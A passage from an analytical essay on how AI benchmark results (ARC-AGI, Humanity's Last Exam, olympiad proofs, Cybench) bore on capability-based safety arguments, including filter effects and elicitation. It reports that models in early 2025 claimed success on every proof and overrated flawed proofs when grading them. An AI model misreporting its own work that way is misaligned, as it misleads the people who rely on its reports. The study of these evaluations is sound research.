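Chollet had also written that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had produced and labelled, a claim that needed revising within weeks. In January 2025, ARC Prize tested R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without such labels. It scored 14%, compared with 15.8% for DeepSeek's R1, which did use them. ARC Prize concluded that human labels are unnecessary in fields where a program can check the answer. Both scores are far below o3's, so they can't show that a model could reach 75% without human labels.

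I think the evidence supports Chollet's main point that something other than a larger GPT was needed, though nobody outside the companies could test scaling GPT-4 alone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%, so plain models were not stuck at 5%. His stronger claims held up less well, because GPT-4o could sometimes produce a new program and, if Lambert is right, o3 is a language model with different training and no new architecture.

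Even someone who correctly explained the plateau would have had trouble predicting how long it would last. The missing method was already public by September 2024, in o1. Chollet noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted in June 2023 at research on language models with search.

### How close were the wrong answers?

A grid puzzle seems well suited to partial credit because a grader can count the correct cells. If a model gets each cell right independently, a 10-by-10 grid behaves like a 100-step task. The model produces a perfect grid 0.6% of the time at 95% accuracy per cell, and 37% of the time at 99%. The share of correct cells would then be an early sign of a jump in perfect grids.

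In the invented puzzle above, a solver who copies the test grid unchanged gets every cell right except those in the largest rectangle. That might earn a score of 85% with no understanding of the puzzle. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which grouped ARC-style puzzles by concept, some human participants gave up and copied the input.

The same study compared wrong answers by hand. People often showed that they had grasped the rule but slipped in applying it, or drew a grid one row too large. GPT-4's errors were harder to categorise, and in 2023 they gave little sign that it was close to solving the puzzles. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023), GPT-4 solved 13 puzzles by writing the answer grid directly, but gave correct reasoning for only three of them.

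By late 2024 near misses had become common. Berman found many programs that were only one or two cells away from a correct answer, and his method worked partly because the model could repair them. On 60 training puzzles, he compared one batch of 200 programs with four rounds of 50. The four rounds solved 45 puzzles and the single batch solved 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 19 of the 45 solutions appeared only in the later rounds, after revision. Partly correct answers were therefore a useful signal, although they came from a system that was already solving half of the test.

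*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) followed ARC Prize's scoring method and found that it marked some correct grids wrong because the model had added brackets or used commas between rows. Long reasoning can also end without a usable answer. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) examined errors by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the training puzzles. At low reasoning effort, 98% of its wrong responses contained a complete but incorrect grid. At high effort only 64% did, and the rest contained no usable grid.

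None of these studies scored GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cell by cell on the same puzzles, so it is unknown whether partial credit would have shown differences between the three models during the plateau. The sampling results did show that a system built on GPT-4o could score above zero, which made sampling the better measure at the time.

### The preview and the released o3

OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. The training puzzles exist so that solvers can learn the format, and the 2024 competition winners also trained on ARC material. But GPT-4o scored 5% with only a prompt, so the 5% and 75.7% scores come from different models that were also prepared differently. Mitchell asked whether o3 could do as well without the training, and no published test has settled the question.

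She also thought 100 puzzles were too few to support strong conclusions. The 95% confidence interval around 75.7% is wide, from about 67% to 83%, but well above 5%. She worried more about whether o3 had learned the abstractions the puzzles are meant to test. She recalled a network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. Testing o3 on variants of puzzles it had solved would help show whether it had learned the abstractions.

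Cost estimates for the preview have changed with OpenAI's prices. At the later price of $80 per million tokens, the 1,024-sample run on 100 puzzles comes to $456,000. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The six-sample run cost little enough to qualify for the public leaderboard, which allowed $10,000 for 500 puzzles.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 used less test-time compute than the preview, was trained further for chat and products, and was not trained directly on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, with seven unanswered puzzles counted as wrong. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned that the quickest answers tend to be for the easiest puzzles, and left the run off its leaderboard.

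The drop from 75.7% to 53% has at least three possible causes (less ARC training, less compute, and a model tuned for different priorities), and nobody has published runs that separate them. The 53% score is still more than ten times GPT-4o's. It also roughly matches what Berman's scaffold achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by generating up to 500 programs per puzzle, but the newer model was available to anyone and needed only a single prompt.

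Later scores are harder to interpret because ARC data has spread. During tests of Google's Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues saw the model refer to the puzzles' colours by their correct numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, but said they could not measure how much it helped. This does not affect the 2024 results in the same way, but it makes any newer score weaker evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

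### A safety argument built on the 5 percent

In mid-2024, a reviewer with only the GPT-4o result would have concluded that language models cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Chollet's theory would have made this conclusion seem stronger, because it offered an explanation for the failure and a reason to expect that larger models would fail too.

The claim about GPT-4o was wrong almost immediately, because the first table on ARC Prize's public leaderboard already included Greenblatt's 43%. The claim about later models held until December, when the best score was 15 times GPT-4o's.

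A reviewer who took the sampling results seriously would have started from 43%, then asked how many attempts an attacker could make and whether the attacker could check each one automatically, as the example pairs allow in ARC. Berman stressed that possible ARC solutions are unusually easy to verify. Attempts to break into a computer are also easy to verify, so 5% would have been the wrong figure to use in the safety case for that threat.

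However, the jump was larger than one would have expected from the sampling results. Over about half a year, the record for systems of this kind rose from 43% to 53.6%, and a buffer based on that pace would have allowed for perhaps ten more points by mid-2025. Two weeks after Berman published his record, the o3 preview beat it by 22 points under the same spending limit.

ARC was also a weak proxy task for most kinds of harm, even by Chollet's own theory. He argued that a language model can reach any level of skill at any task if its training data covers the task well enough. A model could therefore fail every ARC puzzle and still be competent at something dangerous that people have written about at length. A system can also solve ARC puzzles without having dangerous skills. In 2025, *CompressARC*, a network with 76,000 parameters and no prior training, solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles.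 GPT-4o had scored 9% on the public ones.

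## ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam: tests built so that current models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 academic questions, and its builders admitted a question only if leading models got it wrong. ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, has no such rule for language models, but its designers wrote harder puzzles after studying how systems beat ARC-AGI-1. Both tests came out in early 2025, and no model initially scored above 14% on either. Choosing tasks that models fail produces a low starting score, so part of a later rise may come from how the tasks were chosen.

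### What a filter does to a score

Suppose a test builder collects 1,000 candidate questions. A model answers 100 of them correctly half the time and never answers the other 900 correctly, so it would score about 5% on the whole pool. The builder runs the model once and deletes the roughly 50 questions it gets right, which leaves 950 questions and a score of zero. But the model can answer about 50 of those half the time and happened to miss them. On a second run, the same model gets about 25 of them right and scores 25/950, or 2.6%, with no gain in ability.

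More runs shrink this rebound. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, it misses that question in all *k* independent runs with probability (1 − p)^k. Six runs would leave only one or two of the 100 half-solvable questions, and the model would score about 0.1% on the next run.

A model that the builder didn't use in the filter has an advantage. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first, but its 100 half-solvable questions are different ones. The filter removes none of them, so the second model scores about 50/950, or 5.3%, twice the first model's score.

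The effect of selection is limited, though. The filter removes the questions that a model is most likely to answer, so a fresh run can't on average beat the score on the unfiltered pool, which is 5% here. Even if the first model became perfectly reliable on the questions it could sometimes answer, it would score only 5.3% on the filtered set. A higher score requires correct answers to some of the 900 questions that it could never solve. The limit is loose when the filter removes most of the pool, because then the unfiltered score was high.

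### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About three quarters of the questions need an exact short answer, the rest offer five or more options, and there is no partial credit.

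The submission system for Humanity's Last Exam tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before any human reviewed it. Text-only questions were also tested on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then chose among those.

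| Model | Used in the filter | Score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only questions) | No | 13.4% | 80% |

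o1's score shows the same rebound as the worked example. o1 had failed every exact-answer question once during filtering, yet it scored 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to noise, since models guess inconsistently. They chose to keep questions that models sometimes guess correctly, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because reviewers also revised questions after the filter and a different model judged the final answers.

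The lowest scores are also hard to tell from guessing. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the exam, so someone who guessed on all of them and left the rest blank could expect to score up to 4.8%. Four of the eight models scored lower, which is possible because the filter favoured questions whose wrong options models tend to choose.

On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since o1 was used to filter the questions and o3-mini wasn't. Models not used in the filter scored between 3.0% and 13.4%, which gives a rough idea of what that generation could do without the handicap. Selection could therefore explain a few points of an early rise, and perhaps most of the difference between two models in this table, but not the scores that came later.

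In September 2025, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30%, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A year later, the best reported score was 61.4%. When they introduced the benchmark, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

### Search tools, wrong keys and confidence

The models that took the exam at launch could not search the web or run code. After the release, Phan and colleagues used search versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models to look for questions that a model answered correctly with search but wrongly without it. People then checked these questions and removed the ones that were easy to find online, which hardly changed model scores.

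This second filter targeted the search systems of early 2025, and a better searcher may find answers they missed. The questions have also been public since then, so a system with web access could find discussions of them. If the system that scored 61.4% could search, part of its lead over o1 came from searching. The organisers keep a private set of questions to check for overfitting.

The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because it counts a model's correct answer as a failure. If 4% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of those 2,800 would get through and make up more than 20% of the 13,000 questions that passed. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably revisions of the same question. Human reviewers had to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

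Researchers dispute how many wrong answers remain in the exam's answer key. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate from the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Phan and colleagues had experts audit samples and gave the question writers a chance to reply. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. They add that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily look up.

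The disputed answers aren't necessarily wrong. If they all were, a perfect system would score at most about 85%, and a score of 61.4% would amount to about 73% of the questions with correct answer keys. As with the faulty problems in FrontierMath, the errors mostly make later models look weaker than they are.

Each model also gave a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer on the exam. The calibration error measures the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a model that gives 90% confidence but is right 5% of the time has an error of 85%.

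Calibration error added little as an early signal on these results. It fell from 89% for GPT-4o to 83% for o1, while the score rose by 5.3 points. A model that stays about 90% confident will show nearly that change just by getting more answers right. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, with a clearly lower error than o1 and almost the same score, which suggests that it stated lower confidence. Calibration error can also favor a less accurate model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero, while one that is always right with 0% confidence has the worst possible.

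Confidence on individual questions might be more useful. In the worked example, a well-calibrated model would state 50% confidence on about 50 of the surviving questions and close to 0% on the other 900. Those confidence levels would identify the half-solvable questions even on the run where the model missed them all. The models of early 2025 were far too overconfident for this method to work.

In January 2025, the short inability argument would have led to the conclusion that language models can't answer closed questions at the limit of expert knowledge. That was a fair claim about o1's performance on the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but it got o1's academic ability backwards, because roughly four in five attempts to write a question that the filter models couldn't answer had failed. The fuller argument would fail even before considering elicitation, because it requires a proxy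 task that stands for an ability, and the builders had chosen these tasks by looking at the models' results.

### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe testing candidate puzzles for the benchmark on 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. Each scored set has 120 puzzles, and the designers balanced the sets so that people found them equally hard.

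ARC Prize removed the puzzles that too few people solved, so its claim that people can solve every puzzle is also a product of selection. On the remaining puzzles, participants solved 66% of the test grids they tried, so the 100% figure describes people as a group, not a typical person.

Model results played a smaller part in the design of ARC-AGI-2. According to the ARC Prize changelog, its evaluation sets exclude every puzzle that any entry solved in the 2020 contest, when the leading programs used brute-force search. The published procedure doesn't mention removing puzzles that a language model had solved. The designers instead targeted weaknesses they had seen. Many puzzles combine several rules or require steps that each depend on the one before. In others, how the rule applies depends on a detail such as the colour of an outline.

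In May 2025, the released o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, while the program that won the 2020 contest fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. The harder design of ARC-AGI-2 probably lowered scores more than the removal of puzzles solved in 2020. If the removal had been the main cause, the 2020 program should have lost a larger share of its score than o3 did, but it lost a slightly smaller share, although both ARC-AGI-2 scores rest on a few puzzles.

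| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Language models without long reasoning | 0% |
| March 2025 | o3, low compute | About 4% |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.0% (private set) |
| End of 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| End of 2025 | Poetiq's scaffold | 54% |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
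| July 2026 | Best reported system | 92.5% |

The zero score comes from the launch post by ARC Prize (2025), and the scores from the end of 2025 come from a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The Decoder reported the 4% score at a cost of about $200 per puzzle. That cost matches an early estimate for the cheaper run of the o3 preview, so the score probably belongs to the preview.

Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful because, they say, consistent signal appears only above that level. This fits the small sample size. A score of 3.0% means three or four puzzles solved out of 120, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 8%.

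In December 2024, in his ARC Prize post on the o3 result, Chollet wrote that early data suggested ARC-AGI-2 could keep o3 under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score above 95%. The model did stay under 30%, scoring only about a tenth of that figure, though these scores did not come from the 1,024-sample setting. The forecast covered only o3, and anyone who used it to predict how long the test would stay hard would have been wrong within a year.

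In March 2025, a reviewer using the short argument would have concluded that language models, even those that reason at length, can't combine several unfamiliar rules. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, gave this conclusion some theoretical support. In a passage reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), he described the benchmark as showing capability gaps that "do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'". The claim about future models held for about nine months, until the best score passed 50%. The fuller argument was obviously weak in claiming that the gaps would persist, because models had beaten ARC-AGI-1, which had the same format, only three months before ARC-AGI-2 came out.

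It is unclear how much of the rise reflects general reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper on the next version of the test, describes a way to prepare for ARC puzzles without seeing the private ones. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. ARC Prize believes that leading models were trained this way, by accident or on purpose, though its evidence shows only that they know the ARC format. The balanced design of ARC-AGI-2 made such training easier, because public puzzles that were a good guide to the private ones were also good templates for practice puzzles.

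Such practice undermines a score as evidence of general intelligence. It matters much less for a safety argument, because Clymer and colleagues require developers to fine-tune a model on the proxy tasks before they conclude that it can't do them. The NVARC team openly trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on synthetic puzzles, added test-time training, and reached 24% under the contest's tight limits on computation. If someone had run that experiment in March 2025, the 3% score would have looked like the result of too little practice.

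### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players get no instructions and have to find out by trial what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize again tested the games on people, and kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level the first time they played it. To avoid a repeat of ARC-AGI-2, the designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them.

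The scoring does give partial credit, for levels completed and for efficiency. If a typical good human player needs *h* actions for a level and the AI system needs *a*, the level earns about

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A level that the system doesn't finish earns nothing. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. *Schema* (2026), a study that used the 25 public games, counts 183 levels in them, or about seven per game. The weights of seven levels add up to 28, so a system that matches people on level 1 and then gets stuck earns 1/28, or 3.6%, for that game. If it needs twice as many actions, it earns 0.9%.

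Squaring the ratio and weighting later levels more heavily push weak results towards zero, so the partial credit is less informative than it sounds. The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the best score at release as 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In games of seven levels, a system could score 0.5% by finishing only level 1 of every game with 2.7 times as many actions as people need, or by matching people on level 1 in about eight of the 55 games and failing everywhere else. Publishing the number of levels completed alongside the score would distinguish these two cases.

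The same paper contains evidence that models can work out an unfamiliar game by playing it, contrary to what the launch results suggested. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% inside a scaffold from Duke University, which let it run Python code to search its own history of moves. On another game it scored 0.0% with and without the scaffold. ARC Prize took this as proof that scaffolds tuned to known games don't transfer, and left them off its official leaderboard, where models get no tools and only a short general prompt that tells them to win the game and explains how to reply. ARC Prize also predicted that the most general ideas from scaffolds would be built into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had been.

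Scores changed little for two months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It also reports that models often understood what a single action did but failed to turn this into a general rule, which is the nearest thing to an early sign of the later rise. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

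OpenAI then showed how much that score depended on test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning between turns and compress old material when the context filled up. No leading model had got past the first level of one public game under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings. Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, unlike scaffolds built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

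In September 2026, less than six months after ARC-AGI-3 was released, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's standard harness, the scaffold ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models. That was about 125 times the best score at launch. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own context-management features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which under the benchmark's scoring rule is consistent only with the 99.9% score.

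## Olympiad proofs: a case with partial marks from the start

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best school mathematicians, requires proofs. Each of its six problems is worth seven points, 42 in all, and graders give partial credit for real progress on an unfinished proof. A model one step short of a full solution could get six points here but would get nothing on FrontierMath.

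In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*) gave six leading reasoning models the problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest. The best model averaged 2.0 points out of 42, just under 5%, even though partial credit was available from the start.

### The marks in March

The models each wrote four proofs per problem, 144 in total. They were told in the prompt that human judges would mark the work and deduct points for skipped steps. The four graders had been on national teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the last stage of selection. Two of them marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own.

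| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 | Total of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
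| o3-mini, high effort | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The figures are rounded averages over four attempts. No proof earned full marks. Of the 36 entries, 22 are zero, and Problem 1 accounts for more than half of all points.

The ranking by total score also made little sense. o3-mini, which matched top human contestants on the AIME, came last. o1-pro tied with QwQ, although it cost $203 to run and QwQ cost 42 cents. The 1.5 points that put DeepSeek-R1 first could come from a single almost complete proof.

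The marking scheme helps to explain why the graded scores were so low. Problem 1 asks for a proof that, when *n* is a large odd number, every digit of *n^k* written in base 2*n* is bigger than any chosen number. The graders gave one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing. Each step builds on the one before. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, its expected mark is

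q + 3q² + 2q³ + q⁴

The six models averaged about 0.8 on this problem, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.34 and a complete proof about 1% of the time. Doubling *q* would raise the average mark to 2.9 and the rate of complete proofs to 21%. So on Problem 1, partial marks captured something that a count of complete proofs would have missed. This calculation is rough because the graders also gave points for approaches outside the scheme. On the other problems, the models rarely earned even the first point.

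The marks for each problem were slightly more useful than the total. The two problems with the highest average marks in March, 1 and 4, were the two that public models could solve by July. This match would occur by chance about one time in 15. But olympiads usually put an easy problem first on each day, and Problems 1 and 4 came first, so the same two could be guessed from their position alone.

### How the proofs failed

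The graders recorded the first serious error in each solution and classified it as faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a wrong strategy, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. Models also left crucial steps unproven, and o3-mini often called such steps "trivial". Several models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Their calculations were generally good, although DeepSeek-R1 made more mistakes than the others.

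Some errors seemed to come from training. Developers had trained these models by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check, and the models often boxed a final answer even when the problem asked only for a proof. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then gave 2 as the answer. Models also generalized from a few small cases without proof, which can earn full marks on a contest that asks only for a number.

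Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but all six models claimed success every time. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the marking scheme and a correct solution, the two models also overrated the proofs, awarding between 10.5 and 23.8 points to sets that human graders had given between 0.9 and 2.0.

People drew opposite conclusions from this evidence. Petrov and colleagues called the models inadequate for rigorous reasoning at olympiad level and suggested that existing training methods might not be enough. Marcus, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, called the results dismal. But a mathematics writer for Epoch AI, looking at the same contest that month, judged that o3-mini already had much of the raw material for many of the problems and that minor improvements would probably be enough. That judgment,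 recalled in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), turned out to be the best warning on record for this case. The writer reached it by reading the proofs, and the marks alone would not have suggested it.

### Between March and July

Public models improved quickly. A revised version of *Proof or Bluff?*, from June 2025 or later, covers eleven models, and the best averaged around 30%. It added o3, o4-mini, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a May update of DeepSeek-R1, and one of these five presumably got the best score. The Gemini version is dated 25 March, five days after the contest ended. Solutions were public by then, so the later models might have seen them in training.

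In May, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved Problem 2, which was too hard for the two public models.

An earlier warning came in July 2024, when two specialised Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* describes AlphaProof's solution to the hardest of the four as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. The result revealed little about chatbots, but it showed that AI systems could be trained to produce checkable proofs.

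A reviewer judging by final-answer contests alone would have expected models to write successful proofs much earlier than they did. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 averages 91% on four such contests, while the top models score slightly less than 40% on the 2025 IMO.

Repeated sampling might have shown more, but four attempts per problem are too few to tell. A model with a 5% chance of proving a result would fail all four 81% of the time, while 32 independent attempts would include at least one correct proof about 81% of the time. A knockout tournament is one way to find that proof, but a single correct proof among 32 must win five comparisons. If the judge prefers the correct proof in 80% of comparisons, it wins 33% of tournaments. At 95%, it wins 77%. The inflated marks in March suggest that a model would have been a weak judge then, though marking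 a proof is a different task from choosing between two.

MathArena, a project from the same research group, runs models on newly released contests. By July it had used this kind of tournament for the IMO, with each model judging its own proofs, and reported informally that the method raised scores significantly.

### Thirty-five points

The 2025 IMO took place on 15 and 16 July. Just beforehand, Epoch AI's writer gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems. He put the chance of a creative solution, or of any solution to Problem 3 or 6 (traditionally the hardest), at 5%. Within a week, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each announced an experimental language model that solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

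Both models worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours a day. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google had trained its model further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute rather than methods specific to the task.

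IMO coordinators marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. They confirmed the solutions but did not examine the system that produced them. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark its proofs, and all three agreed. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that this marking did not follow the official guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Luong had an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them. The dispute affects OpenAI's claim to a medal more than the evidence that its model can write proofs.

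The problem set was unusually favorable to the models. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is extremely hard. He rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and Problem 6 at 50. The USAMO problem that Deep Think had solved in May has a rating of 30. Epoch AI's writer therefore saw the gold medals mostly as a gain in reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and its solutions had no logical gaps. The outcome he had given a 5% chance technically occurred, because both models solved Problem 3, but that year's Problem 3 was only of medium difficulty.

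No AI system found the right final answer to Problem 6. An OpenAI researcher claimed that the company's model had recognised that it had not solved the problem, which would be a change from March, when every model presented every problem as solved.

### Public models on the same paper

MathArena's human graders also marked models that were public before the IMO. According to Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, none reached a bronze medal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best by a considerable margin. Tomorrow's World Today reports that no public model scored above 13 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Grok 4 scored 5 points (11.9%).

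Accounts of the public models' results conflict. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* says that no public model produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI says that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in the best of its four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. MathArena's graders thought the remaining gaps in the solutions to those two problems were fairly minor and expected quick improvement. Unlike in March, partial marks indicated that full solutions were close, but they gave no advance warning because the experimental models had been tested on the same problems.

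| Contest | System | Who marked it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | Best of six public models | Petrov and colleagues | 2.0 of 42 (4.8%) |
| USAMO, June 2025 or later | Best of eleven public models | Petrov and colleagues | About 30% |
| IMO, July 2025 | Best model public before the contest | MathArena | At most 13 of 42 (31%) |
| IMO, July 2025 | Google's experimental model | IMO coordinators | 35 of 42 (83%) |
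| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Three former medallists | 35 of 42 (83%) |

The headline rise from under 5% to 83% in four months compares different contests, graders and kinds of model. The two USAMO rows are much more comparable because the problems and the marking method stayed the same, and they show a roughly sixfold rise among public models. The IMO rows share a set of problems but not graders, and MathArena's figure already includes the tournament of 32 proofs. A 22-point gap is too wide for differences in marking to explain, so the experimental systems were ahead.

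It is less certain how far the contest models were ahead of public ones. In Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), a Google scientist said the contest model was very close to the Gemini model already on offer. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) claimed gold-level results from the public model with a scaffold and no further training. Nobody had independently verified that claim when Epoch AI described it in August.

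### How long the March conclusion lasted

In March 2025, a reviewer using the short inability argument would have concluded that language models cannot write rigorous proofs. How long that conclusion held depends on how broadly the reviewer stated it.

| Conclusion | What ended it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system can prove olympiad problems | Google's silver medal, July 2024 | Already false |
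| No public language model can complete a USAMO proof | Later public models on Problems 1 and 4 | About three months at most |
| No language model can reach gold level | The two IMO results, July 2025 | Four months |
| No language model can solve the hardest olympiad problems | Nothing by August 2025 | At least five months |

The evidence for the last row is stronger than a contest score. Epoch AI's writer ran o4-mini 100 times on a 2024 IMO problem that he thought required creativity, and it never succeeded. By the rule of three, its success rate on that problem is below about 3% per attempt.

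The fuller argument would have stalled because Petrov and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on proofs. They used one prompt and the developers' recommended settings. Their notes about boxed answers suggested that the models' training had rewarded something other than proofs. Google then supplied much of the missing elicitation through proof data, worked solutions and hints.

Partial marks would have made the error worse for a reviewer who used them to measure the margin of safety. Expert graders looked for partial progress and seldom found any, so the reviewer could reasonably have taken the average of 2 points out of 42 as a wide margin.

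## Cybench: hacking exercises with scored subtasks

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) takes its 40 hacking exercises from four professional capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to find secret strings called flags. Its builders divided every exercise into intermediate questions, so it gives more detailed partial credit than the olympiad proofs, where partial marks in March 2025 were too rare to show how close the models were. The benchmark also measures a skill that safety cases address directly.

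Each exercise's difficulty rating is its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it. The ratings range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they are rough. In the competition that supplied 17 of the exercises, all of them apparently opened at once, so a rating can include time a team spent on other exercises first. Zhang and colleagues estimated one rating, 52 minutes, from an announcement and a guess about when the organisers had released the exercise.

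### Three scores

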